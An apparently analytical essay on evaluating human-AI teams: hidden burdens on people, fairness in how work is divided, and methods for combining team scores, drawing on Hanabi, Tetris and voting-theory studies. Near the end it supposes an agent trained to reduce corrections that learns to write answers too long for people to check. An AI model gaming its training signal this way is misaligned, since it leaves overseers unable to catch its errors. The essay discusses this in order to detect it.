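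Giving people more ways to take part did not always help either. The researchers compared letting the person do just one of three things (answer questions, comment on drafts or approve actions) with letting them do all three. In five of the six kinds of problem, one of the restricted versions did better than the full one, though some of the differences were small. Where a mistake could be dangerous, for example, approval alone prevented every unauthorised action, while the full version prevented 97%. A firm may therefore be able to ask less of its staff without making the team less successful.

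These numbers don't measure how burdensome helping is for a person, because GPT-4.1 played the people. But one comparison suggests that a success rate can leave out some of that burden. In the telecom tasks, success varied by less than 3 percentage points between simulated customers with different personalities, but the agent asked some of them roughly two more questions per task than others.

Counting steps is also a crude way to measure work. Typing "yes" to approve a booking counts as one step, and so might rewriting a page of code. If the agent adds unnecessary steps, the person's share can fall even though they have just as much to do.

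### Partners with the same score

People also care how a partner behaves, and the best evidence on this comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each player can see the other's cards but not their own. The players share a limited supply of hints about each other's cards and try to lay out five suits in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Both players get the same score, so all four aggregate scores depend only on how well the pair did, unless the evaluator adds a measure of the person's experience.

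*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment in which 29 adults played three games with each of two AI partners, without being told which was which. SmartBot followed rules that a programmer had written. Other-Play had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with a method designed for playing with unfamiliar partners, and at the time had the best published results with such partners.

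Scores did not differ significantly between SmartBot and the learned agent, though an experiment with 29 people could easily miss a modest difference. People clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned agent unpredictable and disliked it even when the team scored well. An evaluator who had only the scores would have had no reason to choose SmartBot.

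*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) followed this up with 241 people. The researchers first had many Hanabi agents play one another and measured how each agent behaved. People then played with a selection of these agents, from SmartBot to one that made random legal moves. The team's score had a correlation of 0.35 with people's ratings of its teamwork, and several of the measures of the agents' behaviour correlated more strongly with those ratings.

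A correlation of 0.35 means that the score accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Without the random player, the correlation falls to 0.20 and the share to 4%. An agent that plays at random scores badly and annoys its partner, so including one makes score and approval appear more closely linked than they are among agents a firm might use. The luck of the deal probably weakens the link, because a good partnership can get a bad hand.

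Designers can measure an agent's behaviour before any person has to play with it. But a measure that predicts what people like in Hanabi may predict little about what they like in an office. The game allows no conversation, so a player who doesn't understand a move can't ask about it. Most current agents can explain their actions, although a good explanation may make a person like the agent more without making it a better partner.

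People can like a partner that leaves them worse off. An analyst, for example, might prefer an agent that agrees with everything she says over one that catches her mistakes. Preferences still matter to member outcomes, because people spend their working day with the agent and some will stop using one they dislike.

#### Questionnaires about cooperation

Researchers have often made up their own questions about what an AI partner is like, which makes studies hard to compare. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues developed two standard questionnaires and tested them on 409 people.

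The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers a single task. It includes a question on whether people felt the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve. The Teaming Perception Scale covers the sense of being a team that may develop over repeated tasks. It has questions about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and support, and the partner's. People answer on a scale from 1 to 6.

Ninety-four participants played Hanabi with a human and two artificial partners, 182 checked facts with chatbots of varying helpfulness, and 133 used a route planner for electric cars. The route planner group answered only the first questionnaire, because a planner takes too little initiative to be part of a team. Both questionnaires distinguished between more and less cooperative partners. In the Hanabi study, however, players learned just before answering whether their partner had been human, so any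 preference for the human partner may partly reflect their opinion of machines.

Neither questionnaire measures effort, and a high score for teaming could hide it. Someone who did most of the work might rate their own contribution highly, which would raise the average. An evaluator who wants to know the burden on people should separate the answers about the person's own contribution from those about the partner's.

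### Guaranteeing the weaker player a share

When a team has two or more people, the AI may also decide who does what. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested how people react to this in a shared game of Tetris. Pairs of strangers tried to get the highest team score. Each game had 30 turns of seven blocks, and an algorithm chose who played each turn.

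The algorithm estimated each player's skill from their past scores and usually chose the better one, but gave some extra weight to the player who had taken fewer turns. It also guaranteed each player a minimum share of the turns. With a minimum of 25%, each player got one turn in four, and the algorithm assigned the other two. With 33%, each got one turn in three, and the algorithm assigned the third. With 50%, the players alternated.

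The final data covered 282 people. The researchers compared how much the weaker players, those who did worse in their pair, trusted the system to distribute the blocks well. These players trusted it more with a minimum of 33% than with 25% (p = 0.037). Their trust was also higher with 50% than with 25%, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). The two results are so close that they give no reason to think 33% is better than 50%.

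The weaker players' ratings of fairness did not differ significantly between the three versions. In the 25% version, they rated their own treatment at 3.97 out of 7, while the stronger players rated theirs at 4.82. Some accepted that the better player should get more turns because the aim was a high team score. One participant wrote that this "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

The researchers had expected a more equal division to lower the team's score, because it gave weaker players more turns. They found no significant difference, and the median score was higher when the division was more equal. Weaker players tended to score less per turn in the 25% version. The researchers suggested that these players may have tried less hard when they seldom got to play, but the experiment did not measure effort. Some players may also have been labelled weaker partly because of bad luck, since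 the labels came from the same games as the results.

Claure and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with a similar finding, in which a robot handed out blocks to people building a tower together. How the robot divided the blocks affected how satisfied the builders were with the team, but not how well they did the task. In both experiments, an evaluator who used only the team's result would have missed something the members noticed. The guarantee in the Tetris experiment did not appear to lower the team's result, but the players had earned $1 each for a single game with a stranger. If the members of a real team differ more in skill, or mistakes have worse consequences, a guaranteed share could easily lower the result.

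### Computed fairness and felt fairness

A designer who wants to treat people fairly may give the AI a formula for fairness, like those used to weight the total. The formula helps the people in the team only if it matches what they experience as fair.

In *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, Chang, Trafton and colleagues (2021) showed 95 people a short animation of a robot and two human workers preparing a restaurant. Each worker completed six jobs in every version. The versions differed in whether the robot left both workers equally many jobs they were good at, and whether it spent equal time working alongside each. Viewers' ratings generally agreed with the fairness computed by the formulas. But unfairness of one kind also affected ratings of the other. For example, viewers' ratings of how the robot had divided its time also depended on whether both workers had got to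 use their skills.

The match was much worse when people judged their own treatment. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025), participants decorated cookies in a virtual bakery. Square cookies were harder than letter cookies because people had to build each letter from small boxes instead of dragging whole letters into place. A simulated robot decided who would decorate which kind in each of eight rounds. Participants thought their teammate was another person, but it was a program the researchers had given particular skills and preferences.

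In the first study, six people worked under two algorithms. The efficient one assigned cookies by skill to complete as many as possible. The fair one tried to give both teammates equal opportunity to use their skills and do what they liked. The formula gave the fair algorithm the highest possible rating, 7 out of 7, but participants gave it 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for the efficient one. Teams also completed fewer cookies under the fair algorithm, about 19 instead of 25.

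The researchers got the 7 by rescaling the formula's output to a scale from 1 to 7, not by predicting how people would answer. The ratings also don't show that people found the fair algorithm fairer. Across all six participants, the two algorithms' ratings differed by a total of four points, and one person's change of mind could account for that. Everyone also worked under the efficient algorithm first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

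In their comments, the most skilled participants wanted more chances to do what they were best at, but the fair algorithm gave them fewer to balance the contributions. Some participants judged the division of work by how difficult the cookies were, which the formula did not include. An onlooker may think it fair to give both teammates the same opportunities, while the better decorator feels held back.

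Chang and colleagues then tried a formula based on the psychologist J. Stacy Adams's theory of equity, under which people compare what they get out of their work with what they put in. Under this formula, a division is fair if a teammate with twice the other's skill also gets twice as much preferred work. The new algorithm weighted efficiency at 70% and equity at 30%, and the researchers told participants what each algorithm took into account.

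The seven participants rated the new algorithm 5.14 for respecting preferences, compared with 3.71 for the efficient one. Under the efficient algorithm, the participants had spent all eight rounds on the kind of cookie they were best at and the teammate had spent none. The new algorithm divided those rounds almost equally, but teams made about two fewer cookies, 14.5 instead of 16.3. Ratings of overall fairness hardly differed, at 5.00 and 4.86, a total difference of one rating point across seven people. The researchers asked four of the participants which robot they would choose next time, and two chose each.

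Fairness ratings were higher for both algorithms than in the first study. The explanation may have helped, but the second study also had different participants and a different kind of teammate. The teammate was software, so nobody reported how it felt to be the less skilled member, who stood to lose the most under the efficient algorithm. A firm using a formula like this with real staff would have to ask both people, because one may resent a division that the other finds fair.

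### Will the costs show up in later performance anyway?

Someone who would judge a team only by its results could argue that none of this needs a separate measure. Tired people make mistakes, people who feel badly treated stop trying, and both may resign. If effort and resentment matter, they will eventually lower the success rate, so the evaluator only has to measure for long enough. The weaker Tetris players are some evidence for this, because they may have tried less within a single game.

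One weakness of this answer is that people can keep results high to their own detriment. A clerk who has to correct an AI's bookings may do it after hours so that no customer suffers. The success rate stays at 95%, and only the clerk is worse off. The students who scored well in Overcooked were similarly making up for agents that ignored their openings to cooperate, though only for a few minutes.

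Replacing staff can also remove the evidence that the work wears people out. Suppose three of ten clerks resign in June because they are worn out, and the firm replaces them. Success dips for a month and then returns to normal. By September, the surveys cover only the clerks who chose to stay and the new hires.

A better AI agent can also hide the effect of tiredness on a team's results. If the firm upgrades the agent while the staff are getting more tired, the success rate may still rise. To detect the effect, the evaluator would need to compare teams that have the same agent but different working arrangements.

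But the answer also assumes that a burden matters only if it lowers the team's results, and no experiment can test that assumption. Suppose a firm proved that exhaustion never made its analysts commit more errors or resign. It could then predict results well without measuring exhaustion, but the analysts would still be exhausted. That may be acceptable to an evaluator who wants to predict output. An evaluator who adds up the members' outcomes, or judges the team by its worst-off member, has already decided that the burden itself matters, and so has to count it even if it never affects results.

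#### What five weeks of teamwork revealed

Most studies of mixed teams last for a single session, so there is little evidence about how people's reactions develop. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams for several weeks. Each team discussed a problem with an AI teammate for about ten minutes a week. In nine teams, the AI challenged the students when they agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quieter members to speak and pointed out contributions that had gone unnoticed.

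Students rated the inclusive AI less helpful than the challenging one in every session. Teams with the inclusive AI at first rated their teamwork, such as whether members built on one another's ideas, lower than the other teams did, but by the end they rated it higher. A firm choosing between the two AIs after one session would have picked the challenging one on both measures. By the end, it would have had to decide whether a helpful teammate or a well-functioning team mattered more.

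The evidence for this reversal is limited. There were only 17 teams, and answers to the three questions about teamwork were not very consistent with one another. The researchers also gave both versions of the AI a little more freedom after the first session. Nixon and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison, because both versions changed at the same time. But if the inclusive AI benefited more from the change, part of the reversal would be due to better software rather than to the students getting used to the AI. The researchers analysed four of the sessions and excluded two others, one because of a technical fault and one because its task description was much longer.

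#### What a longer study would have to measure

To find out whether burdens affect later performance, researchers would need to randomly assign teams to different working arrangements and follow them for months. They would need to measure effort from the start, using transcripts to track corrections and reading, working hours to see whether people finish tasks in the evening, and a mental workload questionnaire, like the one Siu and colleagues gave their Hanabi players, to assess attention. If a team has several people, the researchers should record each person's effort and share of the work.

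Questions about trust and efficiency would have to be specific. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) distinguishes trust in the AI, trust between human teammates and trust in the organisation. An agent might win everyone's trust while the people blame one another for its mistakes. The paper also separates faster individual decisions from higher output for the organisation. If an agent helps one analyst finish sooner by passing unclear cases to a colleague, that analyst's decisions are faster but the organisation's output has not risen.

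The study would also have to keep following people who leave, and record why they left. It should record every change to the AI, or keep one group on the old version. It should occasionally test people on the task without the AI, because a person who is losing a skill may perform well until the AI is unavailable.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 85%, such a study would need about 680 independent episodes under each arrangement. Episodes from the same team aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. A small study that found no decline in performance would therefore be weak evidence that the effort had done no harm.

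The central test would be whether how hard people work and how they feel they are treated in the first month predict success and resignations in the sixth, among teams that started with similar success rates. If they do, a firm could use them as an early warning instead of waiting for results to get worse. If people under one arrangement work much harder for six months and their results never suffer, measuring performance for longer would not have revealed the burden.

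## Whether to combine the scores into one number or report several

The main argument for a single number is that somebody still has to choose a design after the evaluator has measured the team's success rate, each person's outcome and perhaps the agent's reward. A firm can run only one of the four designs in the earlier example, so it has to decide whether design 4's extra successes justify the worse outcomes for the staff. If the evaluator puts that judgement into a formula beforehand, other people can criticise it, and nobody can quietly change the criteria to suit a favourite. A single number also provides the ranking for a leaderboard and the one quantity that most learning algorithms need to maximise.

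The argument against combining the scores is that a single number looks like a measurement but depends on weights that somebody chose. Readers who see that one team scored 62 and another 60 seldom ask how other weights would have changed the result. A firm also doesn't need a full ranking to choose a design. If design 3 is best, it doesn't matter whether design 1 is better than design 2.

The table applies four ways of reaching a decision to the four designs, using only the success rate and the two people's outcomes.

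| Method | What the evaluator has to settle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted composite of the success rate and the people's average outcome | The weight on success | Design 3 if the weight is below about 44%, design 4 if it is above |
| A floor for each person, then the highest total | The height of the floor | Design 3 up to 40 points, design 2 from there to 45, no design above 45 |
| A strict order of priorities | Which measure comes first | Design 4 if success does, design 2 if the worst-off person does |
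| A table of separate scores | Nothing in advance | All four remain, because each beats every other on some measure |

### A weighted composite

*Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams* (Schelble, 2025), a set of slides for a US National Academies webinar, shows a composite score from a 2007 study of command-and-control teams. Each team starts with 1,000 points and loses points for each kind of failure. The weights are about 393 for alarms, 319 for missed waypoints, 315 for missed photos and 112 for warnings, so alarms count three and a half times as much as warnings.

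Suppose each deduction is its weight multiplied by a share between 0 and 1. A team that misses 10% of its photos and a team that spends 8% of its time in a state of alarm then both score about 968.5, after losing about 31.5 points. Anyone who wants to help either team improve needs to see the separate deductions.

Schelble recommends fitting the weights to the situation, with more weight on accuracy when errors have serious consequences, on safety procedures when the risk is high, and on speed when time is short. That is sensible, but it means scores from different settings aren't comparable. The composite also leaves out how members felt about the team and the AI, which Schelble would measure separately with surveys.

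In the four-design example, a composite that weights the success rate and the people's average outcome equally gives design 4 62.5 points and designs 1 and 3 60 each. If success counts for 40% and the people's average for 60%, design 3 leads with 59, ahead of design 1 with 58 and design 4 with 57. An evaluator would struggle to justify choosing 50% over 40% for success, yet that choice decides whether person B gets 20 points or 40.

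Equal weights can also favour some measures over others. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) criticises a score that adds up eleven measures, including unmet essential demand, corruption and administrative cost, although nobody has shown that a unit of each is worth the same. If one measure varies between 0 and 1 and another only within a narrow band, the first dominates the total even when both have the same weight. The score's designers drew the weights at random to reflect reasonable disagreement, but this does not correct the arbitrary scales.

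### A floor for each person

The same paper suggests that if some measures represent rights, the evaluator should discard every option that violates them, then compare the rest on welfare. For a mixed team, the evaluator could require at least 30 points for each person. That rules out designs 1 and 4, which leave person B with 10 and 20. Of the remaining two, design 3 has the higher total, by 170 to 135. Raising the minimum to 42 also rules out design 3, which gives person B 40, and leaves only design 2.

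With a floor, we can also choose a design without deciding whether the AI's reward counts. Design 1 has the highest total if the agent is included and there is no floor. With any floor above 10 and up to 40, design 3 wins whether or not the total includes the agent.

With a floor of 30 points, a score of 29 fails and a score of 31 passes, so measurement error can change the result. If that error has a standard deviation of 10, as assumed earlier, a single measurement of person B under design 3 would fall below 30 about 16% of the time, although the true outcome is 40. Averaging four measurements reduces this to about 2%.

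Sometimes no design meets every floor. If the firm requires 30 points for each person and a success rate of 70%, it has to reject all four designs. It then knows that it must look for a fifth design or decide which requirement to relax, which is probably more useful to know than which of the four has the highest composite score.

### Priorities in a strict order

Under a strict order of priorities, the evaluator compares designs on the most important measure and looks at the next one only to break ties. This avoids weights, but ties are rare in measured data, so the first measure usually decides the ranking. If success is the first measure, design 4 would still win even with 0 points for person B.

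Treating small differences as ties, an obvious fix, can make the ranking inconsistent. Suppose design 4 is unavailable and the other designs are ranked first by success. Differences of 5 percentage points or less count as ties, which are broken by the worst-off person's outcome.

- Designs 1 and 3 tie on success (70% and 65%), and design 3 wins because its worst-off person has 40 points instead of 10.
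- Designs 3 and 2 tie on success (65% and 60%), and design 2 wins by 45 points to 40.
- Designs 1 and 2 differ by 10 percentage points, so design 1 wins.

Each design therefore loses to one of the others. A fixed floor avoids this problem because each design passes or fails regardless of the others.

### Separate scores and a 2026 proposal

A table of separate scores keeps the information that the other methods discard. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research should evaluate people and AI working together as well as AI working alone, and they propose 13 metrics of three kinds:

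- **Team task performance:** the quality of the results, the time and resources spent, stability across conditions, and novelty.
- **Human-centric outcomes:** the user's experience, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance on the AI, and sense of control.
- **Collaborative fluency:** communication overhead, shared understanding, responsiveness to the partner, and recovery from mistakes.

The list covers much of what a success rate omits, but none of the metrics measures how several people in one team share the benefits or the work. An evaluator of a larger team would therefore have to report the human outcomes for each person.

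A long table can also leave the reader no closer to a decision. If each of 13 metrics favoured one of two designs at random, one design would win on all of them only about once in 4,000 comparisons. When neither does, readers have to weigh the metrics themselves, perhaps without noticing how they do it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest selecting and weighting metrics by the type of collaboration. They would prioritise how well the person judges when to overrule the AI if the AI recommends and the person decides. If the AI decides and the person supervises, they would look at how many errors the person catches and whether the person can keep paying attention.

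They also propose three levels of testing, because studies with people are slow and expensive. Cheap tests of the AI alone would come first, then tests with simulated people, and finally tests with real participants for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated people based on language models probably show too little tiredness and emotion. This matters to an evaluator interested in burdens, because the earlier levels could eliminate the less tiring designs before real participants try them.

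They suggest starting with a set of real software problems, which developers would tackle alone, with an AI in real time, or by exchanging work with an AI. The AI would also tackle the problems alone. Researchers would measure the number of problems solved, code quality, time, how often developers were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and how well developers coded without help before and after. This design includes both baselines that many studies lack. Its initial metrics don't include mental effort, though the full list does.

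### Normalising lets irrelevant entries decide

Evaluators often normalise measures with different units before combining them, for example by dividing each member's numbers by their range. Hall and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using an example with three outcomes for two agents. The numbers are costs, so lower is better.

| Outcome | Costs at first | Normalised total | Costs after changing only Z | Normalised total |
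|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4 | 2/2 + 4/2 = 3 | 2, 4 | 2/3 + 4/6 = 1.33 |
| Y | 4, 2 | 4/2 + 2/2 = 3 | 4, 2 | 4/3 + 2/6 = 1.67 |
| Z | 3, 3 | 3/2 + 3/2 = 3 | 1, 8 | 1/3 + 8/6 = 1.67 |

At first, each agent's costs have a range of 2, and X and Y tie. After the change to Z, the ranges are 3 and 6, so the second agent's costs count for half as much as the first's. X now beats Y, although neither has changed. This violates the independence condition from Arrow's theorem. It also allows manipulation, because someone who prefers X could propose an option that is terrible for the second agent, knowing that nobody will choose it.

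Scores built from z-scores have the same weakness. A z-score is the distance from the sample's average divided by the sample's standard deviation. The productivity index in *From Task Success to Productive Success* is the z-score of a session's quality minus the z-score of its cost. Suppose one session has a quality grade of 5 and a cost of 3,000, and another has a grade of 4 and a cost of 1,000. If the standard deviation is 1 for grades and 1,500 for costs, the first session's z-score is 1 higher for quality but 1.33 higher for cost, so the second session ranks higher.

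Adding one session that cost 60,000, about as much as the most expensive travel plan in that study, to a sample of 100 with an average cost of 2,000 raises the standard deviation of costs to about 5,900. The better session's extra cost now counts for only 0.34, so that session moves ahead. This kind of index is reasonable for studying patterns within one set of sessions, which is how the researchers used it. It can't show whether a firm is improving over the years, because if every session became twice as expensive, every session's index would stay the same.

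Hall and colleagues suggest normalising against a fixed benchmark instead. For sessions, the evaluator could choose a standard cost and quality before collecting data and keep both when new results come in.

### Combining results from many tasks

A team usually does more than one kind of work, and adding up its results raises the same difficulty with units. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the candidates. Their example is a pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Only the finishing order in each event counts, so nobody has to convert baskets into seconds.

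The evaluator still has to choose a voting rule, and the choice can change the result. In the pentathlon, contestant C beats each rival in most events, so any rule that always elects such a candidate picks C. The Borda count ties A and C, but it ensures that a candidate who wins on two separate groups of tasks also wins when the evaluator merges them. No rule that always returns a definite ranking can have both properties.

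Near-identical entrants can distort Elo ratings, which began in chess and now rank many AI systems. In another example by Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. If ten copies of B enter, the ratings imply that A beats C only 63% of the time. A firm that enters ten versions of the same AI could unintentionally distort its ranking this way.

#### Adding a weak candidate

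Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain how an additional candidate can change the order of the others. Three models compete on nine tasks, and the score is the number of times each model beats another. The first two models have 10 wins each and the third has 7. When a fourth model joins, the second has 19 wins and the first only 16, although the first three finish in the same order as before on every task. (The paper prints 17 instead of 16, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

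In 18 sets of tests, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the best model varied from task to task, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that should not matter. This happened with average scores as well as rankings based on wins. This is awkward for anyone evaluating mixed teams, because people test on several tasks precisely because the tasks differ.

#### When one ranking is defensible

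In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which these problems disappear. They used published results for older language models on exam questions in 57 subjects, and treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters. Adding one model that was less accurate than all the others reversed the order of two existing models in 44 subjects. In 51 subjects, they found three models and three measures for which majority voting ranked the first model above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

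Such circles are less common than this search suggests. Majority voting produced a consistent ranking about 94% of the time across many combinations of models and measures. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, and did so 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A single ranking is therefore easiest to defend when the measures are versions of the same thing, but success, effort and fairness in a mixed team are different things.

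Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting a full ranking if majority voting gives one. If it doesn't, they recommend reporting the candidate that beats all the others or, if there isn't one, a shortlist. The shortlist is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Of 80 other datasets, 40 had a full ranking, 21 had only a winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist.

We can try this on the four designs, counting person A's outcome, person B's outcome and the success rate as one vote each. Design 1 beats design 3 on person A's outcome and success, design 3 beats design 4 on both people's outcomes, and design 4 beats design 1 on person B's outcome and success. All three beat design 2, so they form the shortlist. A drawback of voting on measures is that it ignores how badly a design does on the measure it loses. Here it eliminates design 2, the only design that passes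 a floor of 42 for each person, and keeps the one that leaves person B with 10.

### Scores that people have a reason to game

A flawed score does more harm when somebody benefits from raising it. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that such training gives a perfect result on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else, which is generous to the cheat. These are the medians across all the models:

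| Rule for combining tasks | Exam questions (57 subjects, 22 models) | Reasoning (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

An average is easy to manipulate because a large gain on a few weak subjects can make up for ordinary results elsewhere. The win rate is harder to manipulate because a model has to overtake many rivals on most of the tasks to score well. But HELM, a group of leaderboards, used average scores instead for a new leaderboard in 2025 because the win rate depends on which other models take part and reacted to small differences in scores. No rule in the comparison both resists manipulation well and is unaffected by irrelevant entrants.

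The workplace equivalent of training on the test is improving the measurement without improving the work. A manager whose bonus depends on staff ratings can ask for the ratings right after an easy task. If there is a floor of 30, the manager has a strong reason to raise a rating of 29 to 30 but none to help somebody at 31. If the firm publishes separate scores, the manager can advertise whichever looks best.

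Training an AI on the score creates the same pressure, and the AI gets far more attempts at raising it. Schelble notes that composites used to train AI teammates will have to reward teamwork, and Kulveit and colleagues warn against optimising a signal taken from activity logs before checking that it measures what it is supposed to. For example, an agent trained to reduce the number of corrections might learn to ask better questions, or it might learn to write answers so long that people stop checking them. To find out which it has learned, the firm could survey staff and keep the results out of the training objective. If corrections fall while people report more effort, the agent has probably learned to discourage checking.

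### Disagreement about the rule itself

People may accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether to judge by the sum, the worst-off member's score or the product. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Choosing B gives the higher sum (5 against 4), while choosing S gives the worst-off player more (2 against 1). Nash welfare, the product of the two players' payoffs, is highest if they toss a coin that both can see, because the expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either fixed choice.

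Each rule is defensible, but if one player follows the sum and the other follows the worst-member score, they will choose differently and get nothing, the worst result under both rules. The researchers found such failures among simple learning agents. One type of agent learns the behaviour its own rule recommends and punishes a partner who departs from it. It treats an agent trained on another rule as a cheat, even when that agent is trying to cooperate.

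Agents that could follow more than one rule, and looked for one acceptable to both, cooperated significantly more. But if one agent will accept any reasonable rule, its partner can exploit that flexibility by insisting on whichever rule favours the partner. The same can happen when a manager and staff negotiate over how to judge a team, so it helps to agree on the rule before anyone knows which design it favours.

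Some disagreements of this kind are not serious. Stastny and colleagues give an example with payoffs of 15 and 10 in one outcome and 1 and 11 in another. The first outcome has a higher total, a higher minimum payoff and more equal shares, so no impartial rule would choose the second.

#### Offering a shortlist

If people can't agree on a rule, an evaluator can look for a set of designs that includes a fairly good one for each rule. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding a small set of policies in which, for each rule in the alpha-fair family, from the sum to the worst-member score, at least one policy scores close to the best possible. The method finds the best policy for a rule near the worst-member end, works out how far towards the sum that policy remains good enough, and then finds the best policy for the next stretch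 of rules.

In one example, a health programme with a limited budget has to choose which participants to contact. Under every rule, at least one of three policies achieved at least 60% of the best possible score, and the three helped different age and education groups. Staff could then discuss three plans instead of the value of α. But 60% is a loose standard, and somebody still has to choose one of the three.

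In the four-design example, design 3 alone achieves at least 88% of the best score under every rule in the family. If the standard is 90%, the shortlist also needs design 2, because design 3's worst-off member has 40 points and design 2's has 45. The family doesn't include joint task success, so the shortlist leaves out design 4.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* mentions another method, minimax regret, which can include it. For each rule, the evaluator works out how far each design falls short of the best, then chooses the design whose largest shortfall is smallest. If we use the sum, the worst-member score, the success rate and the geometric mean, the largest shortfalls are 78% for design 1, 33% for design 2, 28% for design 3 and 56% for design 4, so the evaluator chooses design 3.

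That result depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Design 3 succeeds 28% less often than design 4, but it fails three and a half times as often, in 35 episodes out of 100 instead of 10. The shortfall measured in failures is 250% for design 3 and at least 200% for designs 1 and 2, so design 4 wins. Hall and colleagues recommend stating the chosen rule and its parameters as part of a design's specification. Evaluators using a method like this one should also state which outcome they counted.
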